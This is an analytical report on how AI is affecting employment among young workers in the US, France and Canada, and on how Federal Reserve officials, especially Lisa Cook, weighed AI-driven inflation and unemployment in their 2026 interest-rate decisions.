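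Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs, and it has not shown up in base pay. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that one reason is that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is most of what a recent graduate has to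 offer, but worse at replacing what people learn on the job.

The gap is widening, but more slowly than the headlines imply. In 2025 the same researchers reported a 13% decline, after adjusting for changes at each firm. They now use a simpler comparison, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. The increase is therefore four points, not the six found by subtracting the original 13% from 19%. Fortune (2026) reports that the gap has grown by about half a percentage point a month. That is roughly right for the whole period since ChatGPT's release (19 points in 43 months), but over the latest 11 months the gap grew by a little under 0.4 points a month, even though AI improved a great deal in that time.

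AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research arguing that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work.

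Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be hurting them because it can do what college teaches. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT was only released at the end of November that year.

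Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts, not as an estimate of AI's effect. AI is probably part of the explanation, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously hurt young workers most specifically in jobs where people use AI to automate. But AI's effect on young workers nationwide is probably smaller than 19%.

### France and Canada

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) studied hiring on permanent contracts, which strongly protect employees against dismissal. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports their results for more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen 28.3% in the most exposed occupations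 and 7.5% in the least exposed. This 20.8-point gap narrows to 3.8 points among older workers.

The French figure of 20.8 points is for hires and the American 19% is for employment, so they aren't directly comparable. Suppose a bank has 100 junior analysts, and in a normal year 20 leave and it hires 20. If it cuts hiring by 28%, to about 14, it has 94 analysts at the end of the year. If only 15 leave, because jobs elsewhere are scarce too, it has 99, so employment has fallen by 1% even though hiring has fallen by more than a quarter.

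Something like this seems to have happened in France. According to the Banque de France, fewer permanent contracts are ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms. But Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* estimates that firms sign 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year with young people, though this measures AI's effect only if nothing else was depressing hiring in those occupations.

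Canada provides the best evidence against blaming AI. In a January Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes or trade tensions with the United States. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in hiring among young people, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less overall since chatbots like ChatGPT appeared, whatever a job's exposure to AI.

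Other Canadian evidence is less reassuring. The research organization Signal49 found that employers were more likely to cut junior roles because of AI, although it also notes that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI told Statistics Canada it had not changed their employment. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI are having more and more trouble finding a job.

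| | Young workers | Employment overall |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment down 11% in more exposed jobs, up 10% in less exposed jobs | Up about 6% at the firms studied |
| France | Permanent hires down 28.3% in the most exposed jobs, 7.5% in the least exposed | No significant difference at firms that use AI intensively |
| Canada | Hiring down, with little evidence that AI is to blame | Generally up through December 2025, whatever the exposure |

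### Why total unemployment can stay low

A gap between groups can appear even when total employment hasn't fallen. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten who would have become customer service agents become nursing assistants instead, the groups are 90 and 110. Employment in exposed jobs is then 18% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other group, although all 200 people are working.

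Switching occupations seems to explain part of the American numbers. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell only about 2%, much less than the 19% gap might suggest. But switching cannot explain everything, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

Young people in exposed jobs are also a small part of the workforce. If they would have made up 4% of all workers without the gap, a 19% shortfall is about 0.8% of all jobs. If everyone affected were looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 0.8 percentage points higher. If only a quarter were looking, because the rest had found other jobs or stayed in school, it would be about 0.2 points higher. Better hiring elsewhere could easily offset that, and total unemployment did fall between April and August.

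The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. In February, Cook said the transition might reduce labor force participation as well as raise unemployment. If discouraged graduates stop applying, the unemployment rate falls even though nobody has found a job, so the share of young people with jobs is a better early warning.

### Losing jobs before new ones appear

Cook's warning about the medium term assumes that AI can eliminate jobs faster than the economy creates others. An insurance company can stop hiring claims clerks as soon as its software can process claims. New jobs take longer to appear because someone has to think of a product, raise money, find customers and train staff. Clerks who lose their jobs may also have to move or go back to school.

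A simple rule gives the size of the problem. If AI eliminates a steady share of jobs each year, and the people who lose them take a certain time to find new work, then:

extra unemployment = share of jobs lost per year × years needed to find new work

If AI eliminates 0.5% of jobs a year and each lost job takes two years to replace, unemployment is one percentage point higher for as long as the losses continue. The speed of the losses therefore matters as much as their eventual total. The table assumes that AI eliminates 10% of all jobs in total and that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work.

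| Time AI takes to eliminate 10% of jobs | Jobs lost per year | Extra unemployment if new work takes two years | Extra unemployment if it takes four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.5% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 10 years | 1% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 5 years | 2% | 4 points | 8 points |

As evidence that new work will appear, Cook says that 60% of today's occupations did not exist in 1940, and her examples include airplane designer and cybersecurity analyst. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will leave most people permanently without work. But those occupations appeared over more than 80 years, and a clerk who loses a job at 50 cannot wait that long for new ones.

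The number of new jobs also depends on how much money AI saves. Suppose a company replaces ten clerks, who cost it $600,000 a year, with AI that costs $550,000. Its customers or shareholders have $50,000 more to spend, which pays for less than one job elsewhere. If the AI costs $100,000, they have $500,000 more, enough for about eight jobs. Supplying the AI creates some jobs too, though many may be abroad. Fortune reports that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects much smaller productivity gains than Brynjolfsson does. Small gains would probably mean that AI replaces fewer workers, but also that each replacement pays for fewer new jobs.

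Employers' expectations offer some evidence about the next few years. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France early in the year. Of those with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, mostly in a limited or experimental way, and 31% of the users had already seen a productivity gain. Firms expected larger gains over the following three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. They did not expect to cut prices significantly, so their forecasts imply job losses without much of the disinflation Cook hopes for.

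These forecasts point to a moderate loss of jobs. However, a firm can predict its own staffing better than it can predict the new companies that might hire its former employees. Some of Cook's colleagues are less worried. On the day of her February remarks, Fed governor Christopher Waller called fears about jobs "overstated" and AI "a tool", according to Bloomberg. He was responding to a report from the little-known firm Citrini Research that had unsettled the stock market.

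Cook said only that workers would be at risk, which is easier to defend than a prediction of mass unemployment. The slowdown in hiring young people is consistent with an early stage of the transition she describes. Her case would be much stronger if experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI also began to fall behind, or if employers began laying people off rather than just hiring less.

### Unemployment without slack

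The Fed usually responds to rising unemployment by cutting interest rates. In February, Cook argued that this might not work if AI was the cause. Her argument depends on the difference between unemployment caused by weak demand and unemployment caused by a mismatch of skills.

When demand is weak, a restaurant lays off cooks. Lower interest rates encourage spending, so the restaurant hires again. But an insurance company that has automated its claims department will not rehire its clerks when it sells more policies, because the software can process the extra claims. More spending may create vacancies for electricians and nurses, but the clerks cannot fill them without training. Employers instead compete for electricians and nurses who already have jobs, so wages and prices rise while the clerks stay unemployed.

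Economists define slack in the labor market as the amount by which actual unemployment exceeds the lowest rate consistent with stable inflation. That lowest rate is above zero because some people are always between jobs, and it rises when workers' skills are a worse match for the available jobs.

Suppose unemployment and the stable-inflation rate are both 4.1%, and unemployment then rises to 5.1%. Suppose also that inflation falls by 0.3 percentage points a year for each point that unemployment is above the stable-inflation rate, and rises by the same amount for each point that unemployment is below it.

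| | Weak demand | Mismatch of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Actual unemployment | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Stable-inflation rate | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Slack | 1 point | None |
| Change in inflation after a year without rate cuts | Down 0.3 points | None |
| Change in inflation after a year if cuts return unemployment to 4.1% | None | Up 0.3 points |

If demand is weak, rate cuts restore the lost jobs without adding to inflation. If skills are mismatched, the Fed can still push unemployment back to 4.1% for a while, but inflation rises by another 0.3 points for each year unemployment stays there, so 2% inflation becomes nearly 3% after three years. The jobs also go mostly to people AI didn't displace, except where employers become desperate enough to train displaced workers.

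Cook thinks unemployment could rise while the economy is growing strongly. "In a productivity boom such as this", she said, higher unemployment "may not indicate increased slack". That would be true if AI raised output but left some people with skills employers don't want.

But AI can also cause unemployment that involves slack. Suppose productivity rises 3% in a year and spending, after inflation, rises only 2%. Firms then need about 1% fewer workers, even though the economy is growing. If those workers could do the jobs that another 1% of spending would create, lower interest rates would help them without adding to inflation. This applies to a software tester who can move to another employer, but not to one whose whole occupation has vanished. So Cook is right that an AI boom could raise unemployment without creating slack, but rate cuts could still help some workers who lose their jobs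 to AI.

### What the Fed can know in time

The main objection to her argument is that the Fed can observe unemployment but not the unemployment rate that would keep inflation stable. Economists have to infer that rate from how wages and prices behave, often years later. This was especially hard in 2026 because tariffs, oil and chips were all raising prices. An official who saw unemployment at 5.1% and inflation still high might conclude that the labor market had no slack, when it had plenty and the inflation had other causes.

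The Fed has had to judge before how much unemployment monetary policy can reduce. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and some officials and economists blamed much of it on a mismatch between workers' skills and the available jobs. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, argued in 2010 that monetary policy could do little about that part. Over the following decade, unemployment fell to 3.5% while inflation was mostly below 2%. Most of the workers thought to lack the right skills could do the jobs once there were enough openings. Policymakers made the opposite mistake in the 1970s, when they overestimated the slack in the economy and kept interest rates too low, and inflation rose.

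If the Fed mistakes weak demand for mismatch, one extra percentage point of unemployment means about 1.7 million Americans are out of work unnecessarily. If it mistakes mismatch for weak demand, inflation rises by 0.3 points a year in the example, and the Fed later has to raise rates to bring it down. The second error is easier to notice and reverse, but it does more harm when inflation is already above target. Waiting can also turn weak demand into mismatch, because people who are unemployed for a long time lose skills and contacts.

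Data on vacancies, wages and unemployment can help distinguish weak demand from a skills mismatch. If demand is weak, vacancies should fall in most occupations and wage growth should slow generally. If skills are mismatched, unemployment should rise among people from exposed occupations while employers elsewhere still have trouble filling jobs. The fall in Canadian hiring across both more and less exposed jobs looks more like weak demand. The American gap looks more like mismatch, although a young person who never started in an exposed occupation has little to unlearn and may find it easier to move into other work than an experienced clerk would.

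Mismatch is also unlikely to explain all of a rise in unemployment. If unemployment rises to 5.1% and the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation rises to 4.6%, half the increase is slack, and the Fed can reduce unemployment by half a point without adding to inflation. Cook's warning is most useful as a reason not to try to reverse the whole increase with interest rates, but it would be a poor reason to do nothing. This was not urgent in September 2026, since unemployment had been falling.

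### Policies other than interest rates

In February, Cook said that "education, workforce, and other policy that is nonmonetary" might deal with the problem in a more targeted way. The Fed cannot make these decisions, which belong to Congress, the states and employers.

Many economists want governments to act before job losses appear. On July 13, 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, released an open letter saying that leaders "must act now". CapRadio's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

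The four-sentence letter says that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, but "over a vastly shorter time frame". It mentions large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possibilities. This is alarming because of the speed. In the table of job losses, the same number of lost jobs causes four times as much unemployment if AI eliminates them in five years rather than 20.

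A month later, researchers at the same lab reported seeing no widespread job losses. That is consistent with the letter, which is about the next ten years, and Cook expressed both views in Oakland. But the large number of signatures doesn't make the forecast more precise, because people who disagree about how likely mass job losses are can all sign a statement that AI "could" cause them.

The letter calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI toward complementing people, without naming any. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, said in a separate statement quoted by CapRadio that societies should make "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to markets. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts possible policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts.

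Policies can reduce the harm by slowing job losses, shortening the search for new work, or supporting people while they search. A tax change that made hiring cheaper relative to buying software would slow the losses. In the earlier example, reducing losses from 0.5% to 0.4% of jobs a year lowers extra unemployment from 1 point to 0.8. Training that cut the search from two years to one would halve the extra unemployment and reduce the mismatch that makes rate cuts inflationary. Unemployment benefits help people pay the rent while they look for work, but they don't slow job losses or shorten the search.

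The ADP data offer some support for steering, since young workers fared worse mainly where AI automates tasks. But this pattern may reflect the nature of the jobs more than anyone's choice of how to use AI. A subsidy cannot easily turn a tool that answers customers' questions into one that needs a person to work with it. Slowing adoption would also delay the productivity gains on which Cook's hopes for inflation and living standards depend.

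Choosing what to teach in training programs is difficult, and some workers can adapt more easily than others. Brookings describes work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which groups and places are most exposed to AI and which could best cope with losing jobs to it. Training money would do the most good where exposure is high and the ability to adapt is low.

The evidence so far also suggests changing whom these programs serve. American unemployment insurance generally requires a recent work history, so it helps an experienced clerk who loses a job but not a graduate who never gets one, and in 2026 the graduates were having more trouble. If AI is best at what people learn from books, graduates may also benefit less from another classroom course than from a paid apprenticeship, where they can learn what experienced workers know.

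## What AI means for interest rates

Cook voted to raise interest rates twelve days before she warned against using them to fight AI-sector inflation. The two positions are compatible because her warning covered only the prices of chips, computers and software, while she wanted the increase to restrain prices across the economy.

### Cook's case for the September increase

According to Once, Cook said that even as inflation in the AI sector eased, "new and more broadly based price pressures may take its place". Interest rates are better suited to broad price pressures because they affect spending across the economy.

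Inflation had also been above the 2% target for so long that Cook could not treat it as a brief departure. With unemployment low and falling, she thought the labor market was "well positioned to handle an increase in rates".

Taking AI goods out of the inflation figures is one way to check whether Cook was responding only to higher chip prices. Mehrotra and Waugh estimated that AI demand was adding 0.4 percentage points to core inflation and that tariffs were adding 0.2 to 0.4. Subtracting these estimates gives only a rough result because they come from the old price series.

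| Core inflation in August | Cook's estimate | Revised official figure |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Without the effect of AI demand on electronics | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Without that effect or tariffs | 2.6% to 2.8% | 2.2% to 2.4% |

Core inflation stays above 2% in every case, so Cook had grounds for a rate increase even if she ignored chips and software. But in the revised figures, published two weeks after the vote, little of the excess over 2% remains once the effect of tariffs is also removed. Her argument then depends mostly on oil, how long inflation had been high, and the price pressure she expected later in the year.

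A higher policy rate relieves the pressure from data centers mainly by reducing spending elsewhere in the economy. If a developer postpones an apartment building, its electricians can work on a data center without anyone bidding up their wages. Economists expect higher rates to strain small businesses, households that depend on credit and companies outside the AI supply chain, according to *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026).

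September's quarter-point rate increase does not reduce spending much. If a one-point increase eventually lowers spending by 1%, September's lowers it by about $75 billion a year in an economy of a little over $30 trillion. The $2 trillion of announced projects Cook cited might add nearly $200 billion a year to domestic demand, so the increase would offset well under half of that. She left room for more increases, saying that the number and size of further moves would depend on how the economy responded and on the coming months' inflation and jobs data.

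### Looking through supply shocks

Central banks often look through a supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, by leaving interest rates unchanged while it passes. Cook gave the usual reason in her October 1 conversation with Williams, where Saphir reports her saying that higher rates cannot lower the price of oil or end a war but can reduce employment and output.

The delay between a rate increase and its effect on inflation strengthens the argument. Suppose an oil shock raises inflation from 2% to 3% for one year, and the Fed responds with a rate increase that lowers inflation by half a point, starting 18 months later. By then the shock has passed and inflation is back at 2%, so the rate increase pushes it down to 1.5% and some people lose their jobs for no benefit.

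This works only if the shock ends and does not become built into prices and wages. In May, Cook had raised the risk that it would become built in, according to the financial news site investingLive (2026). By October she was also emphasizing that supply shocks had become more frequent, and she said the "optimal response" might now be different.

The table shows why the frequency of shocks and the persistence of inflation matter together. Each shock adds one percentage point to inflation in the year it arrives. In the columns with carryover, half of any inflation above 2% continues into the next year because firms and workers have come to expect it.

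| Year | One shock, no carryover | One shock, half carries over | A shock every year, no carryover | A shock every year, half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

A central bank that looks through every shock in the last column ends up with inflation near 4%, even though each decision seemed sensible on its own. Raising rates would not prevent the next shock, but it could reduce the carryover. A restaurant that pays more for electricity is less able to raise its prices if its customers are cutting back, and a worker with fewer job offers is less able to demand a bigger raise.

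Cook said the best response might depend on which sectors the shocks hit. Higher energy prices can spread through the economy because almost every business uses energy and can pass on the cost, whereas a more expensive game console does not raise anyone else's costs. The same reasoning supports her view that the Fed should tolerate higher prices for AI goods but worry about rising costs for electricity and construction labor.

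AI does not fit the idea of a supply shock very well. Memory chips are scarce because AI companies are buying so many, not because factories have stopped running, though a laptop buyer would see the same shortage either way. Austan Goolsbee told Semafor, in the interview Almazora quotes, that overheated demand takes a long time to get going but "it's hard to get rid of", while supply shocks usually fade on their own. If AI is mainly raising demand, the usual case for looking through its effect on prices is weak.

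Kevin Warsh moved partway toward this view in October. At the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Thailand, he called AI investment a shock to both prices and demand, though he still expected productivity gains over time.

Goldman Sachs provides the best argument for patience. Its economists estimated in October that AI was adding about 0.45 percentage points to core PCE inflation, roughly half of it from measurement problems. They expected the effect to peak at 0.5 points at the end of 2026 and shrink to 0.1 by the end of 2027, as memory and computer prices rose more slowly. An interest rate increase in late 2026 would have much of its effect as that pressure was disappearing.

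But this forecast is close to what Cook expected for AI goods. It rests on memory and computer prices, so it offers little reassurance about construction wages, power costs or spending by shareholders. Even if Goldman is right, core inflation would fall only from about 3.0% to 2.6% as the AI effect fades, and something else would have to remove the rest of the overshoot.

### How AI could raise the neutral rate

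A policy rate restrains the economy if it is above the neutral rate, which Cook described in February as the level of interest rates that is "noninflationary and consistent with maximum employment". Economists usually state the neutral rate after subtracting inflation. The middle of the Fed's range after the September increase was about 3.9%, or about 0.5% after subtracting inflation of 3.4%. If the neutral rate was 1%, the Fed was still stimulating the economy slightly.

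That conclusion depends on the measure of inflation. Borrowers care about future inflation because it determines how easily they can repay. If they expected inflation of 2.5%, the inflation-adjusted policy rate was 1.4%. That would restrain the economy if the neutral rate was 1%, but not if AI had raised it to 1.5%.

Heavy investment can raise the neutral rate by adding to demand. Suppose spending matches what the economy can produce when the interest rate after inflation is 1%. AI companies then invest an extra 0.6% of national output at home, roughly the annual domestic demand implied by Cook's $2 trillion. If each percentage-point increase in interest rates lowers spending by 1%, the rate has to rise to 1.6% to offset the added demand. That is the new neutral rate, and the Fed would add to inflation by keeping the rate at 1%.

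Faster productivity growth can have a similar effect, because people and companies spend more when they expect it. In the simplest textbook model, half a point of extra growth in income per person raises the neutral rate by about half a point, although the historical relationship is much looser.

In February, Cook cited the surge in AI investment despite high interest rates as evidence of a higher neutral rate. This is suggestive, but the largest AI companies can pay for much of their investment from profits, so their spending is weak evidence of how other borrowers respond to interest rates. Home builders have responded strongly to high rates. If weak housing is offsetting the AI boom for reasons other than interest rates, the neutral rate may not have risen much.

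Cook also thought any rise in interest rates could reverse. Once companies have built what they need and the productivity gains have largely arrived, investment may slow. AI could also shift income toward well-off people, who tend to save more. If $100 billion a year moves from workers who save 5% of it to shareholders who save 30%, spending falls by $25 billion, and the Fed needs lower interest rates to keep demand steady.

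### What a simple rule implies

A simple rule puts inflation and the neutral rate together. It is a version of one that the Stanford economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, with unemployment at its sustainable level:

policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + half the gap between inflation and 2%

At 3.4% inflation and a neutral rate of 1%, the rule gives 5.1% (1 + 3.4 + 0.7). If AI has raised the neutral rate to 1.5%, it gives 5.6%. An extra point of inflation raises the result by 1.5 points, because a one-point increase would leave inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged and would not slow spending.

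| Inflation | Neutral rate 1% | Neutral rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (Cook's September estimate) | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| 3.4% (published August figure) | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 3.0% (core) | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 2.6% (core without AI's effect on electronics) | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Two officials could agree on the rule and every published number and still want different interest rates. One who used core inflation, excluded AI goods and put the neutral rate at 1% could think a range of 3.75% to 4.00% was about right. Another who used total inflation and a neutral rate of 1.5% would want rates about 1.7 points higher.

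The Fed does not follow such a rule mechanically, and in September 2026 its policy rate was well below most of these figures. The rule treats a temporary rise in oil prices the same as a lasting rise in rents. It also requires an estimate of the neutral rate, which nobody can observe. In February, Cook played down the use of such estimates in day-to-day decisions, investingLive reports.

Even if Warsh's supply-side argument is right about inflation, the rule also implies that AI might do little to lower interest rates. A half-point rise in productivity growth might lower inflation by 0.3 to 0.5 points, which alone would reduce the rule's policy rate by 0.45 to 0.75 points. But if it also raised the neutral rate by half a point, the net effect would range from a quarter-point cut to almost no change.

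### Other officials in autumn 2026

Several of Cook's colleagues shared her diagnosis but drew different conclusions about how quickly to act. Mary Daly expected the AI shock to last longer than most, but she told Brown and Irwin that the Fed might not need to raise rates again if tariffs, oil and AI "have temporary effects". She still gave that outcome "some probability". More increases would be needed if the shocks lasted longer than forecast or compounded one another, for example if new trade negotiations led to more tariffs.

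Goolsbee was more alarmed, saying in October that the economy was starting to show "aggregate overheating". Business owners in his district complained that they were competing with technology companies for the same electricians, components and land. Their complaints are useful evidence of competition for shared resources, but they come from the firms most affected and do not show how much national inflation that competition causes.

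Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted to slow demand directly. "I'm just trying to pull it back a little bit", she told Reuters, referring to economic growth. She acknowledged that higher rates would reduce share-price gains and slow activity outside AI. Smaller gains would also weaken the wealth effect that worried Cook.

John Williams was less eager to raise rates quickly. On September 24 he called another increase by year-end "reasonable", according to a headline in 华尔街见闻. Five days later he said he saw "no urgency" to raise rates again so soon, Saphir reports. The remarks are consistent, since he could favor an increase in December without wanting one in October.

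Hammack and Williams had votes in 2026, but Daly and Goolsbee did not. In 2027, Daly's San Francisco bank and Goolsbee's Chicago bank get votes, and Hammack's Cleveland bank loses its vote.

### Warsh's task force

Irwin reports that Warsh has assigned the longer-term questions to his AI task force, one of several he has created to reconsider how the Fed operates. The task force's work would be most useful for estimating the neutral interest rate, because that estimate depends on how much AI will raise growth, how soon, and how much companies will invest along the way.

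Its three members, Andreessen, Sharma and Jones, know the technology well, and Jones is an expert on economic growth. All three have ties to companies or investors that benefit from optimism about AI. These ties don't make their conclusions wrong, but a forecast of large, early productivity gains would be more convincing with evidence from firms that buy AI as well as from those that build or finance it.

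The Fed will have more time for such questions from autumn 2027, when one of that year's eight scheduled meetings will cover only strategy, with no vote on rates. Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028. The task force's deadline is the end of 2026, well before the first strategy meeting, so the FOMC will have to set rates for most of 2027 while still considering what AI means for them.

### The pause in October

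When Cook spoke in Oakland, futures prices implied about a 70% chance of another rate increase in October, according to 华尔街见闻. Futures prices reflect the average policy rate traders expect. If traders expect the rate to rise by 0.175 percentage points on average and consider only a quarter-point increase or none, the implied probability of an increase is 70% (0.175 ÷ 0.25).

Two days later, traders expected the Fed to wait, partly because of the milder August inflation figures and partly because Williams had made his "no urgency" remark the day before. The next consumer price report was less comforting, with prices up 3.7% in the year to September and the core rate at 2.6%, slightly above economists' forecast. That raised the odds of an October rate increase, but futures still pointed to a pause followed by a quarter-point rise in December, Almazora reports.

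On October 28, the FOMC voted 10–2 to keep the policy rate at 3.75% to 4.00%, with Cook and Hammack preferring a quarter-point increase. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this was Cook's first dissent since she joined the Fed in 2022, and the first time since October 1992 that a governor and a regional bank president had dissented on the same side. In July, Cook had voted with the majority to hold the rate while three officials dissented in favor of an increase, according to The Standard's *Fed's Cook ready to raise rates if inflation doesn't start easing*.

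Warsh's explanation for waiting was much like Cook's reasoning in Oakland. He said the Fed's job was to keep price changes in some sectors from spreading across the economy (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). He described consumer spending as healthy and said business investment was probably growing at about a double-digit pace. Borrowing had become harder for some companies and households since September, but he was "unwilling and unable to call" financial conditions tight.

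The disagreement was therefore mostly about timing. Warsh told reporters there was an "overwhelming consensus" that the "monetary medicine" was starting to work, but he drew no firm conclusion. Only six weeks had passed since the September increase, long enough for markets to react but too short to judge the effect on inflation. Waiting would reveal more about borrowing and spending, but probably not give a clear answer about prices.

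Aubrey Woessner, an economist at the Indeed Hiring Lab, which studies the job market, told Gioino that the pause was hard to reconcile with the Fed's "unconditional pledge to restore price stability". That criticism is strongest if people are losing confidence in the 2% target. Her colleague Laura Ullrich said inflation expectations had been creeping up, but also called it "pretty incredible" that they had stayed so stable.

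The Fed's October decision to leave rates steady came a day before the September PCE figures. *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026) reports that analysts expected 3.6% inflation, and Revell found that the figures showed an increase from August. Traders were already betting heavily on a December rate increase, with odds of 78% before the October decision, according to Gioino, and 86% that morning, according to Irwin. Both figures come from a tool that exchange operator CME Group updates as prices change.

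### Cook's defense of her dissent

On November 20, Cook explained her vote at the Central Bank of Chile's annual conference in Santiago, in *Speech by Governor Cook on the U.S. economy in global context* (2026). She said the committee might have been able to be patient in other circumstances, but inflation was too high and had been high for too long. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reported in *美联储“鹰风阵阵”！理事库克：需立即进一步加息 滞后行动代价更大* (2026) that she saw almost no sign of inflation falling in the data since September, including the previous week's report.

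PCE inflation had by then exceeded 2% for 67 consecutive months, and Cook said the pressure was no longer just in energy. The Chinese newspaper 证券时报 reports in *美联储加息，又传新消息* (2026) that she pointed to airfares, appliances, furniture, hotels and restaurants. These are a more direct sign of broad inflation than the prices she cited in Oakland, but they do not show what caused it. Oil raises airfares, tariffs raise furniture prices, and higher wages or richer customers can raise restaurant prices. The list therefore supports her case for higher rates better than it supports blaming AI.

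Cook's main argument was that delaying rate increases is risky, because each month of high inflation makes businesses and workers more likely to expect it to continue. If the Fed waits too long, she said, it may need more and larger increases later, which would strain the financial system and hurt households unnecessarily.

In the last column of the earlier table, an official who acts in the first year faces inflation one point above target. One who waits until the third year faces inflation almost two points above target and, under the simple rule, would set the policy rate more than a point higher. If no inflation carries over from year to year, however, the pressure ends when the shocks do, and raising rates early may reduce employment for little benefit. The case for acting early depends on inflation expectations, which in October Warsh still described as anchored.

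Cook also said that interest rates were not restraining AI investment much, according to *美联储理事库克为10月异见投票辩护* (杨, 2026). That is harder to use as an argument for a small increase. If the largest technology companies barely respond to borrowing costs, another quarter point will not stop them, and the Fed will again be relying on everyone else to spend less. It does help explain why she thought September's increase was too small, because the Fed needs a bigger change in interest rates to slow total demand by a given amount when one large group of spenders barely responds to them.

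Cook dissented while President Trump, who wants lower interest rates, was trying to dismiss her over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Supreme Court had sided with her over an earlier attempt to remove her. By late November the White House had scheduled a closed hearing, and her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said she would not take part unless the White House changed some of the procedures, 杨 reports. If Trump succeeded, the FOMC would lose one of the two members who voted for a rate increase in October.

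### Expectations for December

The minutes of the October meeting, published two days before Cook's speech, show that the committee was less divided about the direction of rates than the vote suggests. Supporters of the pause wanted more data, and some thought that spacing out increases would do little harm if investors understood that rates would keep rising. Some officials who had favored an increase said they could accept a pause if the Fed clearly signaled more tightening, 证券时报 reports.

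Such a signal can tighten credit without the Fed raising rates that day, because longer-term borrowing costs depend on where people expect the policy rate to go. If a bank expects a policy rate of 3.9% for two years, it might pay an average of about 3.9% to fund a two-year loan. If it expects 3.9% in the first year and 4.9% in the second, the average rises to about 4.4%, and the bank will charge more for the loan right away.

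Warsh wants to give less of this forward guidance. That leaves him freer to change course, but makes it harder to offer the compromise some of his colleagues wanted. The market analyst Ed Yardeni said Warsh's approach could limit the Fed's flexibility when it most needed it. Other officials were meanwhile giving plenty of guidance. Bank of America's measure of public comments by Fed officials was higher over the two weeks before November 21 than in any similar period since early 2025.

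By late November, markets regarded an increase at the December 8–9 meeting as almost certain, but its size was unsettled. On November 19, Goolsbee declined to rule out a large increase, citing little progress on inflation where officials had expected it to ease, according to EconoTimes' *Chicago Fed's Goolsbee Says Large December Rate Hike Not Ruled Out* (2026). Christopher Waller had made a case for half a point. 杨 reports that traders thought quarter-point increases in both December and January more likely. Either approach would take the policy rate to 4.25% to 4.50% by the end of January, but two smaller increases would let the Fed see another month of data before deciding on the second. Cook did not say in Santiago which she preferred.
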